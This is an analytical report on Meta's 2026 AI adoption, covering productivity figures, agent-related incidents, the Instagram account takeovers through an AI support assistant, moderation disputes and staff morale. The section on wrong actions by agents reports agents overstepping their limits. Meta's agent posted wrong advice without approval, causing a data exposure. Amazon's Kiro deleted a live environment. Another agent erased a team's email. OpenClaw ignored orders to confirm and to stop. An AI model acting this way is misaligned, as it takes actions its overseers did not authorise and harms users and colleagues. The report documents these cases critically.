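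A count of features also doesn't measure how much each one is worth. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in the *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that the company's largest single improvement so far to the ranking of Reels had increased Instagram sessions by 0.15%. Few users would call that a new feature, but on an app with 2 billion daily users, it may be worth more than many features they do notice.

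Users also see a feature some time after engineers write its code. Suppose code changes grew steadily to 3.2 times their old level over 12 months, and features take three months to reach users. The features released at the end would then come from code written when changes were at about 2.4 times the old level, and features per change would have fallen to 0.57 of the earlier rate instead of 0.43. A three-month delay would explain part of the gap but not most of it.

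Orosz links the spring's layoffs and transfers to a string of embarrassing outages. Those staff losses can't explain much of the 220% or the 36%, because Bosworth posted those figures only about two weeks after the layoffs. The incident figures may be more recent, so the loss of experienced engineers could have affected them more. But staff losses can't be the whole cause of Meta's reliability problems, because TechSpot reports that infrastructure teams had flagged "reliability warning signs" as early as March, before the compulsory transfers and the May layoffs.

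Finally, Bosworth compared Meta with itself a year earlier, not with similar teams that had no agents. Some of the extra features might have appeared anyway.

### From a finished edit to a finished feature

An agent might take ten minutes to fix a login page that rejects accented letters, while an engineer would have needed two hours. Someone still has to review the fix, test it with the rest of the app and get approval from the password team. If those steps take two days, users get the working page hardly any sooner.

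If writing code makes up 40% of the work on a feature and agents make this part 3.2 times as fast, the total work falls to 0.6 + 0.4/3.2 = 0.725 of what it was. The same people can then finish 38% more features, or 67% more if writing the code takes no time. The 38% is close to Meta's 36%, even though this example assumes that the agents write faultless code. The gap between 220% and 36% therefore doesn't prove that Meta's agents were bad at programming.

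Testing can absorb part of the gain because more edits mean more combinations that might fail. Coordination can too, particularly where several pods change the same product. A team that can now produce enough code for three new features a month instead of one also may not have three good ideas for features.

Some of the extra changes may have been trivial. Employees who believed that Meta counted their use of AI tools in performance reviews, which Meta later denied, had a reason to let an agent tidy up code comments or to split one edit into five. No public evidence shows how common this was.

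### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company with a more explicit target than Meta's. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the main code. The company let the researchers analyse 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

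It reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using an AI tool, and subtracted the change among other developers whose AI use had stayed the same over the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and reached roughly 1.5 times the old level as they used the tools more.

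The effect on the whole company could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.09 times, because some of the increase affected all developers at once and the method can't show whether AI caused that part. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so some heavy users may have been about to produce more anyway.

He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the engineers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The researchers note that none of their checks measures how much the additional code accomplished.

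Human reviewers couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its old level, almost the same as the rise in code changes at Meta, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84% by the end. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

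The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on incidents, the only kind of harm that Meta's figures measure. Meta may have had the same shortage of reviewers, and Project OT would have made it worse. The company in the study had 50% more reviewers by the end, whereas Meta planned to shrink its teams.

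The age of the code also mattered. Developers who took up AI submitted 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Facebook and Instagram were created long before 2022, although Meta has rewritten parts of both. Engineers starting a new app could therefore gain far more than a pod that inherits an old one.

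### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work through to published software. The researchers used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each new user of a tool with someone who was similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared what the two did next.

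The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task. Developers with all three wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related edits) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the release figure leaves out any effect of the agents that work alone, since these can't publish software themselves.

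The study's increases, to 2.8 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases, are close to Meta's figures of 3.2 and 1.36. Some of the resemblance is probably luck. A release can contain many features, and Bosworth counted code changes in software written for internal use, which the study doesn't cover.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the need for people to review, combine and publish what the tools produce. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the elasticity were zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and if it were very high, more of one could replace the other almost completely.

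A simplified version with one stage shows what this means. If *A* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort that goes into the work after coding, both relative to the old level, output is

*Y* = (½*A*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3).

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. The equal weights are an assumption, not an estimate from the study.

| Situation | Code | Human effort after coding | Output |
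| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents write much more code, same staff | 3.2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited code, same staff | no limit | 1 | 1.26 |
| Half as much human effort again | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.83 |
| 60% of the staff leave, the rest divide their time as before | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 60% of the staff leave, the rest stop writing code | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.00 |

With the same staff, even unlimited code would add almost nothing to the output achieved with 3.2 times as much code. Adding people at the later stages would help far more. Cutting 60% of the staff halves output if the remaining people divide their time as before. If they used to spend half their time writing code and now spend all of it on the later stages, 40% of the people supply 80% of the previous effort on those stages, and output stays the same.

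Meta's planners were in effect betting on the last row. The bet isn't absurd, but it requires agents to do nearly all the coding, and the remaining people to be as good at reviewing and deciding as those who left. It also leaves no spare staff to handle a 70% rise in time spent on incidents.

Even a published product may not attract users. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after release. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

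This research gives some support to Project OT's small teams. Eastwood's article describes making teams smaller as an obvious first step. But Demirer's next step is to put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software, for instance by retraining or hiring people. Meta instead moved many of its engineers to producing training data and laid off others.

Neither study assigned AI tools at random. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) did so in trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who got an assistant completed 26% more tasks, though with the margin of error the increase could be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The assistant only suggested code completions, so the trials provide little evidence about agents.

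Anthropic's figures for its own engineers are far larger. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the company disclosed this share of its code contributions in an October 2026 securities filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures also measure volume. On GitHub, 17.3 times as many lines of code accompanied only 1.3 times as many releases, so a 45-fold increase in code doesn't show how much more Anthropic shipped.

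### Meta's public figures before and after June

In January 2026, Li told investors that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, and that the heaviest users of the AI tools had increased theirs by 80% in a year, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). Axios doesn't define output. The 30% is close to Bosworth's figure for features, which covers a different period. If Li meant code changes, their growth must have sped up enormously within a few months.

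Neither Li nor Zuckerberg updated the 30% figure in their prepared remarks to investors on 29 July. Zuckerberg told them that AI was helping teams "ship faster" and mentioned three new apps, Instagram Instants, Forum and Seller. Li said that Meta had increased the number of launches from its "ranking agents", which help improve recommendations, but didn't say how many there were.

Li also listed AI tokens bought from other companies among the main reasons for Meta's rising costs. Such costs can grow faster than output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. An estimate of Meta's benefit from extra features and the salaries it might save would therefore be too high unless it subtracted the cost of the agents.

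In Meta's third-quarter results in October, Zuckerberg said "we're seeing velocity across the board", but again gave no count of features. Bosworth's figures from early June seem to be the latest detailed ones, and they describe the agents of early 2026 and before. Meta has since released stronger models, including Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. Newer agents may take over more of the testing and review, which would probably raise the number of features more than writing even more code would.

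## Wrong actions by AI agents at Meta

Meta employees were worried about what agents were doing to the company's systems well before Bosworth posted his figures. In March 2026, infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" related to the growing volume of AI-generated code. According to an April post reported by TechSpot, agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

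The March concern would apply even if every change were ordinary, because more changes mean more chances for faults. The April post is about agents doing things an engineer wouldn't do at all. Only these fragments of the posts are public, so outsiders don't know which actions the April post meant, but cases elsewhere show what such actions can look like. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent called Kiro was supposed to fix a fault in a live system. It deleted the whole environment to rebuild it, and the outage lasted 13 hours, according to the magazine Information Age. In an experiment at Northeastern University, a researcher asked an agent to delete one confidential email. The agent had no way to do that, so it reset the email program and erased the whole team's messages.

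In both cases the agent pursued its goal and ignored the side effects. Most engineers would have stopped to ask, if only to avoid blame. Agents also work so fast that one with access to 3,000 files can repeat a mistake in all of them before anyone looks at the first.

Oversight at Meta seems to have been thin that spring. Engineers told Orosz that changes written by an AI and reviewed only by another AI had become very common in the two months before June. He thought the incentives were strange, because staff might lose their jobs for writing code by hand but not for reviewing it badly. Meta denies that it counted AI usage. An AI reviewer catches some faults, but it is a weak check on an AI author if both make the same mistake about the code's purpose.

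### The agent that answered a forum question

The best-documented failure inside the company happened in March. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported it, drawing on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent was similar to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act on users' own files and accounts. Meta's agent then posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval.

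The advice was wrong, and the employee who had asked the question followed it. For almost two hours, engineers could open internal data about employees and users they had no permission to see, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. Some accounts overstate the agent's independence. Information Age says the agent found the question by itself, but The Information, which saw the incident report, says an engineer had set it to work.

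Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled", which is consistent with the exposure only if "mishandled" means misused. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* gives some support for this narrower claim, reporting that a source saw no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access or made the data public. The article adds that other, unspecified problems contributed to the breach. These may have mattered a great deal, because in a well-protected system a second person or an automatic check should stop an employee who follows bad advice from opening sensitive data to colleagues.

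Meta's spokesperson Tracy Clayton put the responsibility on the people involved. A footer had labelled the answer as automated, and the employee's reply in the thread showed that they knew this. "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," Clayton said in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. Clayton added that the exposure wouldn't have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks".

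This is right about the immediate cause, because the agent didn't change any permissions itself. But posting to a forum is an action, and the engineer who had started the agent hadn't approved it. If the agent had shown its answer only to that engineer, they might have spotted the mistake or tested the advice before passing it on. TechYes' *Meta rogue ai agent security incident* (2026), a copy of an article in The Verge, notes that nobody knows whether the engineer had meant to post the answer anyway.

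A month earlier Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, had a similar experience with OpenClaw. Yue asked it to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it to confirm before acting. It started deleting anyway and ignored several orders to stop, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. This was Yue's own experiment, not a Meta product. An instruction to ask first is only more text for the model to take into account, so the agent may not follow it. An email program that requires a person to click a button before anything is deleted would prevent this even if the agent ignored the instruction.

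No agent had taken over anyone's job in this episode, which happened about two months before the May layoffs and before Saba made transfers to Applied AI compulsory. The agent did take over answering questions, a small task that colleagues normally do for each other. Clayton's defence relies on engineers who know enough to recognise bad advice. Project OT would have left fewer such engineers on each team, with fewer colleagues to ask.

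### The Instagram account takeovers

In the second failure, strangers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over prominent Instagram accounts at the end of May 2026. Meta had announced the assistant in March to help people with problems such as password resets, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. One of the accounts was the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, where the strangers posted insults about President Trump. Others belonged to the cosmetics company Sephora, the home-security company SimpliSafe and a senior official of the US Space Force.

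Someone locked out of an account could ask Meta's AI support tool for a link to reset the password. Meta's system failed to check that the email address belonged to the account's owner before sending the link, so a stranger could have it sent to their own address. Meta explained this to Nebraska's attorney general in its *Incident Notification* (2026), dated 5 June, but said that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path". Even after resetting the password, a stranger could not log in to accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

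*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, from internal Meta documents, that about 34,000 accounts were affected and that intruders got into about 20,000 of them. The intruders could see email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates in those accounts, and they changed the user names of more than 3,500. The official number, in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), is 20,225 people. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication that somebody had probably entered after a reset, which likely explains most of the gap between 34,000 and 20,000. Meta called its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of the people who entered the accounts may have been the rightful owners.

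In a filing, Meta's lawyer dated the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Isaac and Tan write that hackers found the bug in May, but the filing is probably more reliable on the dates because it comes from Meta. Orosz says that Meta seems to have noticed only when users complained on social media. On an app with 2 billion daily users, 20,000 bad resets over six weeks are easy to miss among all resets. They would have been much easier to find if Meta had monitored reset links sent to addresses new to the account.

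On the day it discovered the fault, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled every reset link sent through the faulty path. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords. It promised to fix the email check before bringing the tool back, and to review account recovery on its other apps. Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April*, quoting the newsletter This Week in Security, mentions users who said takeovers were continuing even as Instagram began sending notifications.

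Meta made a quick, limited repair. According to the internal documents, it decided "to leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password.

### Whether the AI was to blame

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said some back-end checks had failed but that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself". On the available evidence, this is correct in a narrow sense. The fault that gave away accounts was in the code connected to the model, and an ordinary web form connected to the same code would have sent the same links.

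Critics reply that Meta chose what to connect the model to. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, objected that the support bot could "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". A bot that only explained the steps, or passed unusual requests to a person, could not have done this damage. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) adds that a human support worker might approve a fraudulent request by mistake, but an automated system repeats the mistake at any hour for anyone who discovers it. Support workers do fall for impostors, but one of them would probably have asked why so many owners had new email addresses before the same trick worked 34,000 times in six weeks.

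Stone also defended the agents by saying that, because of them, 30% more users in the United States and Canada had recovered hacked accounts last year. That would be a real benefit, but the figure covers 2025, before Meta announced the assistant, and it has no baseline. A 30% rise amounts to more than 20,225 additional people only if more than about 67,000 had recovered their accounts the year before. The launch was also awkward because Meta had promoted the assistant as a safety improvement, as Koebler (2026) pointed out in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"*.

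### Whether staff losses caused the Instagram failure

After talking to people inside Meta, Orosz concluded that "AI was at the heart of this outage", along with deep cuts to the security teams. His contacts told him that Instagram's Trust and Safety team had lost around half its staff to data work and layoffs, including some of its most senior people. This team would normally have monitored for break-ins.

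Orosz's evidence about AI-written code is weaker than his conclusion. He says only that the faulty change "looked like" one of the many that one AI had written and another had reviewed, and Meta hasn't confirmed this. Meta published a detailed account after its seven-hour outage in 2021, and Orosz complains that it had not done so this time. The record showing who or what wrote the change, and who reviewed it and when, isn't public.

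The dates also limit how much the staff losses can explain.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Meta announces the support assistant | – |
| 9 April | Saba tells selected engineers that they have to move | – |
| 17 April | First known misuse | 0 |
| Late April | Product teams have to give up engineers, by Orosz's account | about 10 |
| 20 May | Layoffs | 33 |
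| 31 May | Meta discovers the breach | 44 |

Strangers were exploiting the bug 33 days before the layoffs, so the layoffs can't have caused it. The transfers probably didn't either, unless the security engineers were among the first transferred and the faulty change was made in the week after 9 April. The loss of staff more plausibly delayed the bug's discovery and so increased the damage. For most of those six weeks, the team that should have raised the alarm was shrinking, and its remaining members were waiting to hear whether they still had jobs. This explanation depends on Orosz's anonymous contacts being right about the 50%.

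Orosz finds it suspicious that Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, announced his departure on 2 June, the day after the company dealt with the incident. He guesses that Rosen had warned against weakening the security teams and nobody listened, but executives usually negotiate their departures for longer than two days.

It is also unclear whether the assistant replaced anyone. It did work that a human support agent could do, but there are no public figures on how many people handled Instagram account recovery before it, or whether Meta let them go.

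### Content moderation

The latest dispute is about moderation, the work of deciding which posts and accounts break Meta's rules. On 25 November 2026 the Guardian reported on reduced moderation teams and wrongful removals, but Meta says its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than humans and finds 10% more violations.

Both sides could be right, because moderators can err by leaving up a post that breaks the rules or by taking down one that doesn't. If Meta's 13% covers both kinds of mistake together, wrongful removals may have increased. The example below applies Meta's two percentages to invented numbers for the human reviewers.

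| 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 break the rules | Human reviewers | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violations found | 800 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 |
| Permitted posts removed | 200 | 228 |
| All mistakes | 400 | 348 |

In this example, the AI finds 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes, but wrongly removes 14% more posts. Wrongful removals would fall with other starting numbers, so the example doesn't show that they rose at Meta. But because they could have risen, the two percentages can't refute the Guardian's report unless Meta counted wrongful removals separately.

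Even if the 13% refers only to wrongful removals, their total number also depends on how many decisions are made. An AI system can judge far more posts than people can, and once it makes 15% more decisions (1/0.87), it wrongly removes as many posts as people did. The comparison also has to use the same posts for the AI system and for people. Companies often give software the obvious cases and people the difficult ones, which makes the people look less accurate than they are.

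A count of mistakes also leaves out how long each one lasts. Someone who sells cakes through Instagram loses orders every day the account is down. If human reviewers wrongly remove 100 accounts and colleagues restore each one after two days, the owners lose 200 days of access in total. If AI wrongly removes 87 and a smaller team takes a week to resolve each appeal, they lose 609. Smaller teams could therefore leave users worse off even if the AI were more accurate in every respect.

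Of the three episodes, AI most plausibly did work in place of people in the moderation one. The agent in March gave advice and the one on Instagram ran a support chat, but a moderation system makes decisions that a moderator would otherwise make. This doesn't link the smaller teams to Project OT, though. Meta has long used outside contractors for much of its moderation, and they aren't counted in its headcount or among the 8,000 people it laid off in May.

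### Authority before reliability

Critics commonly say Meta let agents do more before it knew how reliable they were. Andrew Philp of the security company TrendAI made this point about agents in general to Information Age in March. He compared them to children with a short attention span who care about the outcome but can't work out the consequences of their actions, and asked whether it was responsible to give them as much freedom as an experienced developer. TrendAI sells protection against such risks, so Philp has an interest in the answer, but the Kiro case and Yue's inbox both fit his description.

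The order of events partly supports the criticism. Meta announced the support assistant in the same month as its Sev 1 incident. By April, its staff were writing about disruptive agents. In early June, days after discovering the Instagram breach, Meta introduced a "business agent" that other companies can use to take bookings and complete transactions with customers. If Meta had made wider use of agents conditional on a clean record, it would have slowed down at some point in those months.

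A basic test of a password reset should find a missing check on an email address. Either nobody ran that test on this route through the software, or a later change broke the check and nobody repeated the test. Meta may still have tested each product thoroughly and missed the fault, but it hasn't published results of such tests. After the Instagram breach, an employee wrote to colleagues that "security testing is a continuous process", which is true of any large system.

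Meta had also begun to use AI to assess the risks of new features and products. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) criticised this decision in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, arguing that AI is unsuited to the task. They work for EPIC, a privacy group that has long been critical of Meta. Their objection would apply directly to the Instagram case if an AI had assessed the support assistant before its launch, but there is no evidence that one did.

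Meta's best defence is the one it gave in March, that a human could have posted the same bad advice. This is true, and it is fair to compare agents with real employees, who also give wrong answers and delete the wrong files. Whether the comparison favours Meta depends on how many answers the agents give and whose answers they replace. Suppose 100 engineers each answer five forum questions a week and get 4% of them wrong, for a total of 20 wrong answers. An agent with half that error rate would give 10 wrong answers if it took over the same 500 questions. But if the engineers carry on as before and the agent answers another 1,500 questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered, the total rises to 50.

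People also treat a colleague's answer differently from an AI agent's. An engineer who has worked on the permissions system for years will usually say when they are unsure, and others know whom to trust on which subject. A footer labeling an answer as automated is a reason to be careful, but it appears under good and bad answers alike, so readers can't use it to tell them apart.

Amazon, too, blamed human error for the Kiro outage. Still, its leaders told staff in March that they would increase oversight of AI-assisted code changes, according to Landymore. The steps Meta has announced cover only account recovery.

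Relying on people to check may also get harder as agents improve. Information Age cites an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which about 20% of new users let the agent act without approving each step, compared with over 40% of more experienced users. The experienced users may have learned which tasks are safe to leave to the agent, or they may have stopped checking. If Meta's engineers behave the same way, the "other checks" that Clayton wanted in March will become rarer as the agents make fewer mistakes.

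## Staff protest, morale and the claim of a mercenary culture

Meta relied on its engineers to catch the agents' mistakes, but by the spring of 2026 many of them feared for their jobs and were angry with the company. Some protests came before 19 May, when Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round, and could have influenced his decision, while others came later.

### Protests before 19 May

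Employees complained online for months before they put up any posters. Paul (2026), in *Meta employees launch protest against mouse-tracking tech at US offices*, reported on 12 May that they had "seethed" about the layoffs on internal platforms and other forums. The activity tracking, which Meta announced in April, prompted many more complaints. According to Politis, some employees confronted Andrew Bosworth because he was in charge of the AI transformation.

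When employees asked how to switch the software off, Bosworth answered that there was no opt-out on a work laptop, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*. Business Today's *Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth is revamping Meta's workforce with AI-driven efforts* (2026) reported in late May that he advised those worried about privacy not to use personal email on company devices. Neither exchange has an exact public date. The first must have come before early June, when Meta let people pause the recording, and probably came soon after the April announcement.

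Staff also replied to executives' posts with pictures of elephants, The Next Web reports. Tina explains that the layoffs were the elephant in the room, which everyone knew about and the company ignored. These pictures have no public date either. The joke would have worked best between 13 March, when Reuters first reported the plans, and 23 April, when Meta confirmed the May layoffs. But Meta still hadn't confirmed a second round, so employees could have kept using it after that.

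On 12 May the protest spread to Meta's offices. Employees left flyers in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers, headed "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports flyers in at least five US offices. They promoted the petition against the activity tracking. Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, a US law that protects most employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone responded by repeating an earlier statement that Meta's models needed real examples of how people use computers.

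The petition had more than 1,000 signatures within about a week, according to CXM's *The AI Backlash Arrives*, and more than 1,600 by mid-June. The eventual total of over 1,800 was only about 2% of Meta's workforce. The share was higher among US employees, the only ones whose computers had the software. Signing took some courage because Meta was about to choose 8,000 people to lay off, so the petition probably understates the opposition.

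### The union drive in Britain

By 12 May a group of British employees had started recruiting for United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW), a branch of the Communication Workers Union. They named their website Leanin.uk, after the book by Meta's former chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg. Eleanor Payne, a UTAW organiser, told Paul that staff faced "devastating job cuts, draconian surveillance" and having to train the systems meant to replace them. The group doesn't seem to have published a list of demands.

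One of the founders, a Meta employee in London, told Bansal in June that they had faced a choice between quitting and doing something. They changed their name on internal platforms to "Union Rep" and told colleagues that 500 sign-ups would be enough for recognition, which obliges an employer to negotiate with a union. The drive had "a good number of sign ups" after a few weeks, and the founder wanted to go from hundreds of sign-ups to thousands.

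The figure of 500 is probably too optimistic. If an employer refuses to recognise a union, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on such cases. According to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), the committee can accept the application only if at least 10% of the workers the union wants to represent are members, and the government plans to set this threshold between 2% and 10%. In a group of 5,000 workers, 500 members would meet even the 10% threshold, but the union would normally still have to win a ballot.

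Winning has become easier, though. Under the old rules, at least 40% of the whole group had to vote in favour (2,000 people in this example). Now a simple majority of the votes is enough, so 751 people could win if 1,500 voted. But this kind of compulsory recognition only covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, so Meta could still refuse to negotiate about how it uses AI, which is what the founder most wanted to change. There seems to be no public news of the drive since June.

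### Protests after the layoffs

In the first half of June, an employee interrupted an internal presentation that thousands of employees could join with a tirade about "being the company's bitch", and asked the presenters to pass on an insult to one of Meta's AI executives. WIRED heard a recording and reported the incident that Friday, according to Mediaite's *Meta Employee Hijacks Livestreamed Meeting and Rants About Top Exec*. The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’* calls the outburst the loudest sign yet of trouble in Applied AI.

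It was still only one person's outburst. A remark by Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, is better evidence of how bad things were, because executives usually play down such problems. According to a WIRED passage that Gergely Orosz quotes, Cox spoke of the "insanity of this company" at a meeting for Instagram staff around the same time and compared their work to running a marathon in a hailstorm.

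Some employees protested with dark humour. One asked in an internal chat that Bansal saw, "Getting drafted, can I switch with someone getting laid off instead?" On 1 July, after Meta had suspended the tracking, The Straits Times reported that another had posted a meme from the television series *The Office* with the text "0 days since our last nonsense".

### The fall in the Pulse survey

Meta surveys its employees' mood every six months in its Pulse survey. Reuters reported that favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55% between two surveys. Meta has not published the dates of those surveys, the questions or the number of respondents.

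Reuters published the lower figure on 26 August, so employees answered the survey before then. If it was held in April, they were waiting to hear whether they would lose their jobs. A July survey would have missed most of the people Meta had laid off, and the remaining employees would have had some weeks to get over the shock.

The meaning of "favourable sentiment" also depends on the survey's wording, and the figure may be the answer to one question or an average of many. Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel report in *Does Facebook Make the World Better?* that 50% of employees said they believed the company made the world better in an earlier Pulse survey, from around the time Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021. An employee could easily keep that belief and still be furious about a transfer.

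If thousands of people answered, the fall is too large to be chance. A change in who answered could explain part of it, since angry people may be more likely to respond. But for that alone to lower the result to 55%, unhappy employees would have to be 2.3 times as likely as happy ones to answer the second survey, assuming both groups were equally likely to answer the first. If 90% of the unhappy employees answered, for example, only 39% of the happy ones would have. That is hard to believe, so morale almost certainly fell.

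Bosworth told an internal meeting on 2 June that morale might not be at its lowest point in Meta's 20 years but was "definitely up there", according to The Dallas Express' *Meta CTO* (2026). He compared the mood to that after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

### Orosz's argument about mercenaries

Orosz thinks the damage goes beyond low morale. In an August article on resignations, which doesn't mention Project OT, Orosz wondered whether Meta had created a "mercenary" culture by treating its engineers as interchangeable. After Reuters disclosed the plan, Orosz wrote that Meta was creating such a culture, "knowingly or not".

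The argument is that doing good work offers employees little protection if Meta may lay them off whenever AI becomes good enough to do that work. It then makes sense for them to earn as much as possible while looking for something safer. The people with the best offers leave first, and the rest stay for the money, or because they have a work visa or no better option. Orosz expects such a company to lose to competitors whose employees believe in what they are making.

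One commentator describes Meta's culture as "mercenary", drawing on Orosz's interviews and on reasoning about incentives. No known survey has measured whether Meta's employees care more about money than they used to.

The incentive is real, and it affects even Meta's attempts to keep people. Suppose an engineer gets a grant of $600,000 in shares, a third of which vests (becomes the engineer's property) at the end of each of the next three years. If Meta lays the engineer off, the engineer loses the shares that have not yet vested.

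| Yearly risk of layoff | Chance of still having the job after three years | Average value of the grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | $600,000 |
| 10% | 73% | $488,000 |
| 25% | 42% | $347,000 |
| 50% | 13% | $175,000 |

Employees' perceived risk of being laid off matters here as much as the actual risk. An AI infrastructure engineer told Orosz that, before 20 May, they had put their chance of being let go at 50%, five times the share of staff that Meta laid off. Their team may have been in more danger than most, but four weeks of waiting probably also made the threat look bigger. The perceived risk similarly reduces the value of anything else that pays off only for people who stay, such as spending a year learning how an old system works.

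### Evidence that people left

Orosz, citing data from the founder of interviewing.io, reported that many more Meta employees signed up in May than a year earlier for the service, which prepares engineers for job interviews. But 8,000 people received layoff notices that month, and their job searches alone could explain the increase.

Long-serving engineers told Orosz that Meta used not to make counteroffers to people who resigned. In the summer of 2026 it began offering some of them $400,000 to more than $1 million in shares. Orosz spoke to seven senior engineers, all at staff or principal level, about these offers. The largest went to people who were leaving for Anthropic or OpenAI. The change suggests that Meta was worried about whom it was losing.

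The grants often failed to keep engineers. Of three who were leaving for Anthropic, two turned Meta's offer down, and the third accepted it but left a month later. Another engineer, whom Meta had moved to data work, was ready to join Google for less pay. When Meta offered shares, the engineer told Google, which raised its offer above Meta's.

This is good evidence that Meta was losing people it wanted to keep, but it doesn't show how many. If a tenth of Meta's roughly 25,000 engineers leave in a normal year, almost 50 leave each week, so a reporter could find seven unhappy ones at any time. The grants also don't prove that the best engineers left first. Orosz's contacts hadn't heard of any offers to mid-level engineers, but those engineers may have been resigning just as often without Meta trying to stop them.

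There seems to be no public figure for resignations across Meta in 2026. A year earlier, two engineers joined the company for each one who left, according to figures from the investment firm SignalFire in Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). The same ratio for 2026 would help show whether more engineers were leaving, though a lower ratio could also mean that Meta was hiring less.

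Named departures add little evidence about morale. Andrew Tulloch, an AI researcher whose pay package was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, had resigned by early September after less than a year, but gave no reason, according to Calcalist's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit*. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013, is also sometimes mentioned, but he left at the end of 2025, before the Hawaii retreat.

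### Were the people who stayed mercenaries?

Several of the departing employees Orosz describes were not especially interested in money. One was the engineer who would have taken a pay cut to join Google. Another became more determined to leave after receiving extra shares, out of bitterness at having no control over their work. A start-up founder won over the AI infrastructure engineer partly with more equity and partly by convincing them that they would matter there as a person. These cases are compatible with Orosz's argument, which is mainly about the people who remain, though there is less evidence about them.

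One engineer who had decided to quit agreed to stay until the end of the year after managers hinted at a share grant that could exceed $1 million, which fits the claim of a mercenary culture well. But the AI infrastructure engineer listed familiarity with the work, relationships with colleagues, a scale few other companies have and fairly light on-call duty as attractions of Meta, along with high pay. They turned down two outside offers after getting a supportive manager, but left a month later.

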